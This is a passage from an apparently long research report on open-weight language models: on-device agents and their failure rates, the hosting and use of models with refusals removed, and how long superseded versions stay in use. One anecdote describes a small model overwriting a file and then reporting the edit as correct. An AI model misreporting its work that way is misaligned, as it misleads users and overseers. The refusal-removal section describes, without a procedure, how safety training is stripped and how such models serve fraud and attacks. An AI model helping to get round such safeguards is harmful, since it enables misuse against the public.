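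| Ministral 3 3B | Mistral AI | 3.8 | 1.9 | 256,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 4.7 | 2.4 | 262,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Google | 5.1 | 2.6 | 128,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google | 8.0 | 4.0 | 128,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral AI | 8.8 | 4.4 | 256,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 9.7 | 4.9 | 262,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Google | 12 | 6.0 | 256,000 | Apache 2.0 |

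The MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use. The Decoder reported that Google's earlier Gemma models had a more restrictive licence. Liquid AI's licence has required companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more to make a separate agreement for commercial use.

Gemma 4 E2B has 5.1 billion parameters, although its name suggests 2 billion. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the "E" stands for "effective", because many of the parameters sit in tables used only for quick lookups. In one test on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, the 2.6 GB file took only 1.5 GB of memory, probably because most of those tables stayed in storage.

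Gemma, Qwen and Liquid AI's LFM are probably the most important model families on phones. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* compares models that fit in 8 GB, and its default charts include models from all three families' developers but none from Microsoft or Mistral. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini is also nearly two years old.

Small agent models vary widely in size. FunctionGemma has 270 million parameters, and *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) describes a version that covers seven kinds of phone action. That makes it closer to a voice-command system than to a general agent. Google aims Gemma 4 12B at laptops with at least 16 GB of memory (Gangwar, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, 2026). Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) introduces a mixture-of-experts model that would need about 12 GB of memory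 at 4 bits per parameter but uses only 2 billion of its 24 billion parameters for each token.

PrismML shrank Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B to about 1.1 bits per parameter. The shrunken model takes 3.9 GB, compared with 18 GB for a 4-bit version, so it fits on an iPhone 17 Pro, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). PrismML says the model can carry out long agent tasks, but such heavy quantization is a reason for caution. Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, found that 4-bit versions of small models scored about twice as high on average as 2-bit versions, although PrismML uses a different method.

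Apple's on-device models do similar work but are closed. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that the larger one, Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Any program on a suitable Mac can call it, but Apple's licence forbids reverse-engineering it. Google's Gemini Nano plays a similar role on Android.

### Moving a dinner in the calendar

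Suppose a phone receives the message "Can we move Friday's dinner to 8?" An agent program gives the model the message, today's date and descriptions of three functions for finding, creating and updating calendar entries. The model should start with the find function, because it doesn't yet know which entry to change. It writes a tool call in JSON, a structured text format, with Friday's date and "dinner" as arguments.

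The program checks that the function exists and that the arguments have the right form, then runs the search. The calendar returns an entry for a dinner from 7 to 9 p.m., with its identifier. The model calls the update function with that identifier and a new time of 8 to 10 p.m. The program then reads the entry back, compares it with the request and shows the user the change.

*Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of this task, turning text about an event into calendar fields. On 867 new examples, the 517 MB model Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.036 out of 1 as released and 0.818 after training for the task. Claude Sonnet 5, a large closed model, scored 0.621 when given five examples. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on the exact format that the test scores, while Claude ran with its reasoning switched off. Still, an app with one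 narrow job can use a model that would be far too weak as a general agent.

Training helped much less on a broader function-calling test. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.808 as released and 0.816 after training, compared with 0.870 for Claude.

### How small models fail

In the calendar example, a model that chose the create function would leave two dinners in the calendar. It could also choose the right function but write the time in a form that the calendar can't read. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) examined 200 failures by three small models, including two older Qwen models. In about 32% of cases, the model tried to call a tool, but the call was invalid, for instance because an argument was missing. In most of the others, it replied in ordinary sentences without calling a tool.

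A program can automatically reject an invalid call, but a valid call with the wrong contents is harder to catch. When a request lacks a required detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking, according to research reviewed in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). For example, a model might book a restaurant table for two when the user didn't give the number of guests.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a mistake, an agent that succeeds at each step with probability *p* completes an *n*-step task with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 steps, 95% success per step gives about 36% overall, and 99% gives about 82%.

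Letting a model retry failed steps can make it much more likely to finish a task. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes all 20 steps of a task about 36% of the time without retries. If invalid calls make up 32% of failures and the program catches only those, giving the model one retry for each, the completion rate rises to about 49%. If the program could catch every failure, the rate would be about 95%.

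Mistakes aren't always independent, though, and a retry helps little if the model repeats the same one. In a single anecdotal report, a user commenting on Liquid AI's announcement of LFM2.5-2.6B said the model overwrote a whole file, read it again and still reported that the edit was correct.

Direct evidence that errors compound in this way is thin. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots for analysing code, Qwen 72B got 25.0% of results right when it chose its own tools and 58.3% with a design that left it less to decide. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters got 15% right when they chose their own tools. Qwen 72B averaged 4.8 steps, so compounding alone would explain its 25% if each step succeeded about 75% of the time. The experiment didn't separate compounding from other causes.

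### Scores beside larger models

Liquid AI compared five small models in Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026). All scores are out of 100.

| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (function calls) | 56.9 | 37.0 | 46.4 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use) | 77.8 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
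| Claw-Eval (agent tasks in English) | 62.9 | 53.1 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| BrowseComp+ (research questions) | 26.9 | 8.3 | 15.9 | 24.5 | 27.2 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Liquid AI ran these tests on its own model and its competitors', so independent tests might produce a different ranking. The low banking scores are more convincing, since the company had no reason to make its own model look bad.

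The best of the 56 models that LLM Reference's *BFCL* lists for the same version of the test scored 77.5, about 17 points above Qwen3.5-9B. That score dates from April, so the gap to the best current models may be wider. Agentic tasks and multi-turn conversations make up 70% of the BFCL score, so a model could make every single-turn call correctly, decline whenever no tool fits, and still score only 30.

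Larger laptop models do better on some agent tests, but results vary widely. Liquid AI reports AutomationBench scores of 27.7 for its 24-billion-parameter model and 8.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is about 50% larger.

### Speed, heat and battery

Phones have no fans, so they slow down as they heat up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B write the same essay 20 times in a row on each device, with one-second pauses between runs.

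| Device | Fastest (tokens per second) | Sustained | Tokens written in 20 essays | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 16,400 | 5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 12,900 | 7% |
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050 | 138.9 | 131.7 | 35,800 | 12% |

The Galaxy ran with its screen off and with settings chosen to limit overheating, so it would probably slow down more in ordinary use.

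At the iPhone's sustained speed, writing the 15,500 output tokens of the hypothetical bug fix would take about 11 minutes and use about 5% of the battery, not counting the input. Many people would accept that. Context length and accuracy are bigger obstacles. The repair's last call contains 65,000 tokens, but the limit was 2,048 in this test and is 16,000 in Artificial Analysis' main phone charts. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete only about 20% of 31-step repairs.

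Cheap phones run small models far more slowly than flagships do. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-0.6B at 72 tokens a second on a OnePlus 15, a current flagship, and 1.7 on a Redmi 9A, a budget phone. With the same software, the Redmi would take over a minute just to read a 256-token prompt.

Liquid AI reports 30 tokens a second for LFM2.5-2.6B on a phone and 220 on Apple's M5 Max, a top laptop chip. Liquid AI's 24-billion-parameter model reaches 184 on the same chip. A more ordinary Intel laptop ran Gemma 4 E2B at 30 to 48 tokens a second, according to a model card on Hugging Face.

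Guégain and Coignion found that a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14 used about three times as much energy per token as a server processing many requests together, as a busy host does. But the phones used less than the same server did when it handled one request at a time, as a small self-hoster's server often would.

### Devices able to run a model and devices running one

Phone sales are a poor guide to how many phones run open-weight models, and memory size alone doesn't determine which phones can. Li and colleagues tried 364 combinations of phone, model, precision, software and processor, and 76 failed to run. The size of the weights explained fewer than half of these failures.

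In July 2026 Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the chip in its Pixel phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that it brought offline smart-home control and hands-free device commands to the Pixel 10. However, *Lokales KI-Modell* (Stegmüller) reports that the model is a 3.11 GB package and that the software kit for building apps with it is still a developer beta. Pixel 10 sales therefore show only how many phones could run the model.

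There are a few documented apps. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper about building a mobile app, describes one that offers Gemma 4 E2B on phones with at least 8 GB of memory and Qwen3 0.6B on phones with at least 2 GB. *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026) describes running a customised Gemma on a Pixel 8 Pro to list the foods in a photo, though this is not really an agent. Neither source gives a number of users.

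Closed models have an easier route onto devices because they come with the operating system. macOS 27 put Core Advanced on every Mac that can run Apple Intelligence, according to Simon, though many owners may never use it. In *Gemma 4*, Google invites Android developers to build trial agents on Gemma that will later work with Gemini Nano 4, so an app that starts on an open-weight model could reach the public on a closed one. The number of phones running an open-weight agent model is unknown.

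### Sending hard requests to the cloud

An app can also divide the work between the phone and a server. Since 2024, Apple Intelligence has handled simpler requests on the device and sent harder ones to larger models on Apple's servers. An app built on open-weight models could do the same by sorting requests in advance, for example by length or type.

Alternatively, the app can try the small model first and use the server only if the output fails a check. In the calendar example, it might send the message to a hosted model after two invalid calls. This works well for broken JSON, but a valid call with the wrong date would pass the check, so the app wouldn't send the message to the hosted model. In a third design, a large hosted model plans the task and the phone's model handles steps that involve private messages.

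The choice of local model can also depend on battery level. Guégain and Coignion suggest running Qwen3 4B when the phone is fully charged and switching to Llama 3.2 1B as the battery runs down. That would save energy, but the agent might fail at a task on a low battery that it could complete on a full charge.

These designs can handle most requests on the phone while a server processes most of the tokens. If a phone handles 90 short requests a day at 500 tokens each and sends ten long tasks to a server at 100,000 tokens each, it handles 90% of the requests but only about 4% of the tokens. The company running the server would receive the long tasks and could refuse them.

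## Models with refusals removed: where they are used

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A refusal-removed model, often called "uncensored" or "abliterated", is a version modified to refuse much less or not at all. People make these versions by editing a model's weights directly or training it further.

Several companies openly host models with refusals removed, and many people use them through apps that someone else runs. Many accounts nonetheless assume that users run the models themselves, which would mean that hosts have little to do with this kind of use. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, says it is hard to know what people do with the models because they run on users' own computers.

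### How many there are

Three studies counted models with refusals removed on Hugging Face: *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The last two counted repositories, the pages that hold a model's files.

| Study | How the researchers found the models | Count | Main weakness |
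|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Followed links from known examples to related models and training data | 11,598 models | Includes models that never learned to refuse |
| Sokhansanj | Searched for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "roleplay" | 8,608 repositories by September 2025 | Includes role-play models that may still refuse |
| 10a Labs | Searched for keywords and had GPT-5 sort the results | 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies by March 2026 | Nobody checked the sorting by hand |

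The download counts depend heavily on how each study defines these models. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an ordinary base model that had no safety training to remove. It has more than 19 million downloads, nearly half as many as all of Sokhansanj's repositories combined (43.1 million).

Sokhansanj also tested whether the modifications work by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Sokhansanj chose the 20 partly because they looked modified, so the result doesn't show that all 8,608 repositories contain models with refusals removed.

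10a Labs used the narrowest definition and has the most recent data. Its figures imply that Llama and Qwen are each the base of about 30% of the repositories. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Qwen, not to a preference for Chinese models.

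Before an automated tool for making refusal-removed models appeared in November 2025, people published about 89 original ones a month. Afterwards, they published about 338 a month. This shows that the models have become easier to make, but not that more people use them. All the downloads Sokhansanj tracked total only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

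Downloads are also concentrated among a few publishers. Of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's data, the top 20 had 85.8% of downloads.

### Files made for home computers

The file formats suggest that people run these models themselves. Sokhansanj found llama.cpp's GGUF files in 53.5% of repositories. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming graphics card even at 16 bits per parameter. In 10a Labs' data, compressed copies make up about two-thirds of the repositories. Not all of these copies are for home use, since data-centre software such as vLLM can also run some of the formats.

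One of Sokhansanj's results seems to contradict this, but the study probably misclassified many compressed models, because Sokhansanj inferred the formats from repositories' descriptions without checking the files. Quantized models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would suggest that most people download the large original files and run them on more powerful machines. However, a single account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies, had 21.5% of all downloads.

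The true share could therefore be well above 10.1%, but download counts aren't a reliable way to measure it. Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately, which inflates the total for compressed models, and automated systems may download the originals to compress them. Download counts also don't show whether a model went to a laptop, a rented GPU or a commercial host.

Scans of exposed servers give little evidence of where models with refusals removed are used. SentinelLABS found at least 201 Ollama hosts with standard "uncensored" instructions, or about 0.1% of the 175,108 hosts in its study. Operators give these instructions to a model without changing its weights, so the 201 could include ordinary models that still refuse. The count also leaves out refusal-removed models without such instructions, so the number of exposed servers with refusal-removed models could be much higher.

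### One operator, many users

Software built on these models gives a better idea of where they run. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend a refusal-removed model. The instructions mention Ollama in 43% of these projects and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. About 5% (77 projects) use either the API of Venice, a company that sells access to uncensored models, or a model made for Venice. Other projects may use other hosts.

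These projects have an average of only seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so many may have few users besides their author.

One person can also run a model for many others, which is a more serious complication. In 110 of the projects, the code mentions a connection to the messaging app Telegram, where a bot can answer anyone who writes to it. Even if the bot's operator is self-hosting, the people who message it are using a model that someone else runs.

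Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI web applications from seven directories and found that 52 used uncensored models. One of these reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. That service might appear only once in a count of deployments, but in a count of users it would carry as much weight as 14,000 hobbyists with their own copies.

Criminal services had already used this arrangement. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, found that sellers often offered an uncensored model through their own interface. Two of the four uncensored models it identified were closed models from OpenAI, so some of these services didn't need a copy of the weights.

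### Companies that host them openly

Cloud hosts can sell access to uncensored models without going through OpenRouter. Featherless' *best uncensored ai models 2026* (2026) reports 781 models under the company's "uncensored" filter in July. Customers pay $25 a month for unlimited tokens and don't have to download anything. Sokhansanj calls cloud hosting of uncensored models rare, but bases this on OpenRouter, where only one of 529 models was uncensored in October 2025.

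Venice sells a wider range of models, including mainstream closed ones. It also commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Dolphin, the group that made it, reports in *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* that a later role-play version became the default for all Venice users. Some of them may therefore use a refusal-removed model without choosing to. Dolphin also publishes that version as GGUF files, so people can use the same model through a host or run it at home.

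The only public figures for hosted volume come from OpenRouter, and the volumes are very small. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists a single host for the commissioned model. In October 2026, OpenRouter gave the model's volume as 1.38 billion tokens, without stating the period. Even if that was one day's traffic, it was less than 0.01% of what the gateway handled. According to OpenRouter, a free version of the model processed about 22 million tokens a day in April, about as many as 20 of the hypothetical bug fixes from earlier sections would use.

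SillyTavern, an interface for chatting with fictional characters, is one of the largest users of the paid version, at 409 million tokens. People normally install it on their own computers and connect it to a model of their choice, which can be hosted. Someone running SillyTavern on a laptop may therefore appear to be self-hosting even though all their messages go to Venice.

There are no public traffic figures for the uncensored models on Featherless or on Venice's own website and app. Uncensored models could easily get more traffic there than on OpenRouter, since a customer who wants one has little reason to go through a general gateway.

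Featherless advertises a promise not to log prompts or answers. A host that keeps no such logs would still have customers' billing details and could withdraw a model, but it would have no stored conversations to show a regulator.

Hugging Face distributes most of these models, and its written rules are stricter. Lin and colleagues say that uploading uncensored models breaks its content policy, but that the company acts only when users report them. Developers' licences don't seem to restrict use much either, since at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind the web applications were used in ways that broke their licences.

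### Why role-play is weak evidence

Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. They suggest that open models are attractive for role-play partly because content filters restrict them less. The data don't show that much of this traffic went to models with refusals removed, or that people mostly use such models through hosts.

Most role-play doesn't need a model with refusals removed. An automatic classifier put nearly 60% of role-play tokens under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If open models' role-play had the same mix, adult role-play would be about 8% of their tokens, and ordinary models will write some of it too.

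Closed models, whose weights users can't modify, handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 and still handled 42% late in the year. Among open models, DeepSeek's own releases were especially popular for role-play and casual conversation, which often made up more than two-thirds of their use. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model on OpenRouter, and it could hardly account for half of all open-model traffic.

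Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay", so a model trained only to stay in character could also count as uncensored.

### Why people want these models

There seems to be no representative survey of users' reasons for choosing a refusal-removed model. The available evidence comes from sellers, software projects, forums and interviews.

Featherless says most people turn to uncensored models for creative writing and role-play, because ordinary models break character to refuse. This may well be true, since Featherless can see which models its customers choose, but it also has more reason to advertise fiction than fraud. It also recommends models for security research, where an ordinary model may refuse to write an attack that a tester needs.

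General chatbots make up 37% of the GitHub projects in 10a Labs' data, while cybersecurity tools and document processing make up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 25% of all the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The other 75% could have harmful or legitimate uses. These percentages count published projects, so they are a poor estimate of how often people use the models for crime. One popular chatbot could have more users than all the malicious projects together.

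Criminal interest in these models is well documented, though its scale is unclear. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. NPR reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing.

Others object to refusals on principle. The developer of a popular tool for removing them told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and called the result a "stifling intellectual climate". Some users are annoyed that chatbots refuse harmless requests. A researcher told NPR that police might also use models with refusals removed to simulate terrorist attacks.

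None of these studies observed models with refusals removed working as agents. SentinelLABS didn't report how many of the 201 servers with "uncensored" instructions supported tool calls. Some of the 257 cybersecurity tools in 10a Labs' data may be agents, but published code doesn't show that anyone runs it. Featherless lists models that can call tools but gives no usage figures. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the repositories hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which tend to fail at long agent tasks whether or not their refusals have been removed.

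### Do self-hosters use them most?

Models with refusals removed are probably used more through self-hosting than through OpenRouter. The rough estimate in an earlier section for all use on personal machines was about 1.4 trillion tokens a day. If these models made up 0.1% of that, their self-hosted use would match OpenRouter's 1.38 billion tokens, even if OpenRouter's figure covers only one day.

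The comparison with all hosted use is much less certain. If refusal-removed models made up 1% of local use, they would account for about 14 billion tokens a day, as much as roughly 120,000 average local users. Venice, Featherless and the many role-play websites could plausibly have that many customers between them, and some may be heavy users.

The claim is therefore well supported for developers and hobbyists who seek out and install models with refusals removed, but unproven for users as a whole. Many people may reach these models through a website or bot whose operator runs the model or buys access from a host. For agents, there isn't enough evidence to say which channel is more common.

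## How long superseded versions stay in use

When a developer releases a new version of a model, the old one can lose most of its share of traffic while still handling nearly as much traffic as before. Four measures of what happens to the old version often give different results.

| Measure | Example from autumn 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 7.3% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November | Falls whenever other traffic grows |
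| Absolute traffic | V4.1 Flash processed 15.4 trillion tokens that week | A few heavy users can dominate it |
| Number of places running it | ModelIndex listed 36 providers for GLM 5.2 in late October | Counts an idle server the same as a busy one |
| Availability | GLM 5.2's MIT licence lets people keep and share the weights indefinitely | Doesn't show whether anyone uses the model |

By that November week, DeepSeek's October update, V4.1 Flash 1017, had led OpenRouter's rankings for five weeks. The older V4.1 Flash processed only 1% fewer tokens than the week before, according to Liu. OpenRouter's total grew 8.25%, so the old version's share of tokens fell by nearly 9%. At those rates, its share would halve in about eight weeks and its token count in more than a year, though one week of data is too little for a forecast. The old version was still processing more than twice as many tokens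 as all of OpenRouter's models combined had a year earlier.

### What Vercel's 81% leaves open

In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models that had not been there six months earlier, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026). It would be easy to conclude that customers had abandoned the older models, but that depends on how much total traffic grew. Every token six months earlier ran on a model that was on the gateway at the time, so the traffic those models kept is:

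traffic kept = share now on older models × growth in total traffic

If total traffic had quadrupled, the remaining 19% would equal 76% of the earlier total. Vercel's monthly growth figures start in May, so growth in the first half of the period has to be assumed. Tokens grew 20% in May (Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026*, 2026), 29% in June (Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026*, 2026), and 59% in July, so July's total was about 2.5 times April's.

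| Growth over the six months | Assumption | Traffic the older models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | No growth before May | 47% |
| 4 times | Round figure | 76% |
| 5.3 times | Growth needed for no loss at all | 100% |
| 6.2 times | Threefold growth from February to May, as on OpenRouter | 117% |

Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* reports that OpenRouter handled 1 trillion tokens a day in February and more than 3 trillion in May. The comparison with OpenRouter probably overstates Vercel's growth, because Sacra found that OpenRouter's traffic nearly tripled between March and June, while Vercel's grew only 55% between April and June. Even so, the older models probably kept at least half of their traffic and may have kept nearly all of it.

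Use of some older models was growing. OpenAI's tokens on the gateway nearly doubled in July, and 85% of the increase went to GPT-5-Nano, a cheap closed model from August 2025. By Vercel's figures, GPT-5-Nano's increase was about 5% of all July tokens, or more than a quarter of the 19% that went to older models. An older model is also not superseded if its developer hasn't released a replacement of the same size and price.

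In November, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported from Vercel's data that models have a "half-life" of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. If the half-life refers to share of traffic, growth in total traffic could explain much of it. When total traffic grows by a fraction *g* each month, a model whose own traffic stays constant loses half of its share in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) months. That is about six and a half weeks at July's growth rate of 59%, and ten weeks at the average rate from April to July.

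### How fast customers move to a successor

Vercel's reports also follow individual model families, comparing an old version with its direct replacement. Only the first two families in the table are open-weight.

| New version | Time since launch | Share of the family's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | About two weeks | 76% of the whole month's tokens |
| Kimi K3 | About two weeks | 82% in the last week of July |
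| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First full month | Most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Second month | Most |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | End of launch month | 7% |

The older Claude versions remained available, so Vercel can fairly say that customers chose to move. Price seems to matter too, since Gemini 3.0 Flash, which cost less than Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept 90% of the family's tokens.

Kimi K3's 82% share of Kimi traffic came mostly from new work rather than work moved from older versions. Kimi's total traffic more than quadrupled in July, while the older versions' volume fell only slightly. K3's requests were also about twelve times as long as K2.5's. If requests to the other older versions were about as long as K2.5's, K3 received only about 28% of Kimi requests.

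Customers also differ widely in how often they switch. Vercel found that three in five teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a quarter of their mix of models, while one in four changed less than a tenth. Use of an old version can therefore fall quickly on average while a stable group of customers keeps using it. Databricks' customers may include such a group, since its charts updated on 2 November still named GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash beside their successors. But the charts cover several months, so the labels could reflect earlier use.

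### OpenRouter's "glass slipper"

Retention data track users instead of tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users into monthly cohorts for each model and counted how many came back to it in later months. They also counted users who skipped a month and then returned, so retention could rise as well as fall.

Most cohorts shrank quickly, but about 40% of the May 2025 cohort for Claude 4 Sonnet and the June 2025 cohort for Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active in month 5. Later cohorts for those models had substantially lower retention. GPT-4o Mini's only lasting cohort was from its launch in July 2024.

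Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect, after Cinderella. They suggest that some jobs are too hard or too expensive for every existing model, so people try each new release on them. When a model is the first to do such a job well, its users build their software around it and have little reason to leave. People who arrive later mostly have jobs that several models can do, and they keep switching models.

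The retention curves fit this explanation, but they don't rule out others. People who adopt a model at launch may simply be heavier users of AI, and later adopters have more competing models to try. Someone who sends one request a month also counts as much in the curves as a company that sends a million. A customer who moves from OpenRouter to the developer's own service looks like one who stopped using the model.

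These figures are also limited evidence about superseded versions. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 at the end of September 2025, so if May is month 0, the 40% figure for month 5 reflects use just after its successor came out. Google didn't replace Gemini 2.5 Pro until mid-November, so most of its curve covers a period when the model was still current.

Open-weight models had no comparable cohorts. Llama 4 Maverick kept few users from any month. DeepSeek's retention curves were erratic. Some users left and came back, so retention rose around month 3 for the April 2025 cohort of R1 and around month 2 for the July 2025 cohort of V3-0324. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. A price cut or the return of free capacity could also have brought them back.

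### When hosts remove a version

A customer who buys tokens can keep using an old version only while some host sells it, and notice periods vary widely. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025, it kept the previous version, V3.1-Terminus, on a temporary address until 15 October, which gave customers a little over two weeks to compare the two. V3.1-Terminus had come out only a week before V3.2-Exp, so DeepSeek's own service offered it for less than a month. Under its Bedrock policy at the time, Amazon promised to keep a model available for at least 12 months after launch and to give at least six months' notice before removing it.

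These examples are too few to establish a typical notice period. They suggest that a large cloud provider's catalogue suits companies that upgrade slowly, while a model developer's own service can force an upgrade within weeks.

When one host removes an open-weight model, others can still offer it. Z.ai replaced GLM 5.2 on 18 August 2026, nine weeks after releasing it. In late October, GLM 5.2 still had 36 listings on ModelIndex, some of them duplicates. GLM 5.3 had 42 earlier that month. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, but the older model still had 11 hosts in tests published by He and colleagues in 2026.

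Old versions do tend to lose their low price. As customers leave, fewer of them share the cost of the servers, so the cost per token rises until the host raises the price or drops the model. The remaining customers can then pay for a dedicated deployment or rent a GPU and install the files themselves. Some users of old versions may therefore switch from hosted services to self-hosting, which would make a version seem to fall out of use in gateway records even though people still ran it.

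### Old versions on people's own machines

Runpod's logs of its rented machines are the most direct evidence of which model versions people self-host. In March 2026, Runpod reported that older Llama versions were still common and that Llama 4, released almost a year earlier, was nearly absent.

Llama 4's absence from Runpod probably has as much to do with the model as with self-hosters being slow to upgrade. Llama 4 was a poor replacement for many of them. Its smallest version, Scout, has 109 billion parameters and needs about 55 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs 4 GB, so a customer running it on a small GPU couldn't switch to Scout. Llama 4 Maverick also failed to keep users on OpenRouter, where they didn't need to buy hardware.

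Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 are the most common model families on the exposed Ollama servers that SentinelLABS and Censys found, but only Gemma 2 is clearly a superseded generation. Ollama's family labels describe a model's design, and several generations can share one. Ollama labels Qwen2.5 as "qwen2" and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model as "llama", while Gemma 3 has a separate label from Gemma 2. A model on a server's disk also may not have been used for months.

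Download counts are worse evidence of how old the models in use are. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was the most downloaded model in Ollama's library in May 2026, but that ranking counts all downloads since each model's release. Monthly counts would miss people who keep one copy for years, and would overstate use when automated tests download the same old model every day.

### Why companies pin a version

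Pinning a version means setting software to keep calling one named version until somebody changes it. Companies do this mainly because they have to repeat their tests when they switch models. An agent's instructions, tool descriptions and error handling all depend on how a particular model behaves. A successor might score better overall but write dates in a different format, or stop asking for confirmation before it deletes a file.

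Upgrading to a new version can take much longer than changing the model's name in a settings file. Bartak (2026), in *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change*, describes losing one day when a government ban removed a model overnight, and a month to a version upgrade Bartak chose to make. This is one developer's experience, but if every upgrade took a month, following every release would be hard to justify. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 nine weeks after GLM 5.2, and GLM 5.4 fifteen weeks after that. At a month per upgrade, a company that adopted each one would spend between a quarter and half of its time upgrading.

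Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a company's own data, ties the company more tightly to one version. The fine-tuning works only with the version it started from, so the company has to train and test again to upgrade. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, so users who moved to the newer model stayed on the same open-weight base. Nearly all of Fireworks' tokens come from customised models whose starting versions are unknown, so a large amount of traffic could be running on superseded versions under new names.

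Certification matters in fewer industries but can keep a version in use for longer. A bank may need its risk department to approve a model, and a hospital may have validated an agent with one specific set of weights. A new version can require another review even if it is better. This gives these organisations good reason to prefer open weights on their own machines, or a contract that guarantees long notice before a version is retired.

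Hardware can also keep an operator on an older version, as with the institute whose eight H200s can run Kimi K2.5 but not the full K3. A pinned version keeps any security weakness that the developer fixed in a later one. A host can tell all its customers about the weakness, but a developer has no list of the people who downloaded the weights.

### Does self-hosted use age more slowly?

Superseded versions probably stay in use longer among self-hosters than among customers of hosted services. Hosted customers can often switch by changing one line, and a host can eventually force them to. A self-hoster has to download, install and test the new version, and the old one keeps working if they do nothing.

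Llama allows the best comparison between hosted services and self-hosting. By January 2026, no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, while older Llama versions were still common on Runpod around that time. But OpenRouter ranks models by tokens and Runpod's logs record installations, so part of the difference could come from small deployments that process few tokens. Self-hosters also aren't all slow to upgrade. A hobbyist who enjoys trying new models may replace one within days, while a bank on Bedrock waits for its risk department to approve the change.

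A survival curve would settle the matter. It would start on the day a successor comes out and follow everyone who was using the old version, estimating what fraction still use it after one month, two months and so on. Users who disappear from the data need careful treatment, because they may not have stopped. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the fraction who stay in each period, counting only those still under observation:

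*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number under observation in a period and *d* is the number who stop using the old version.

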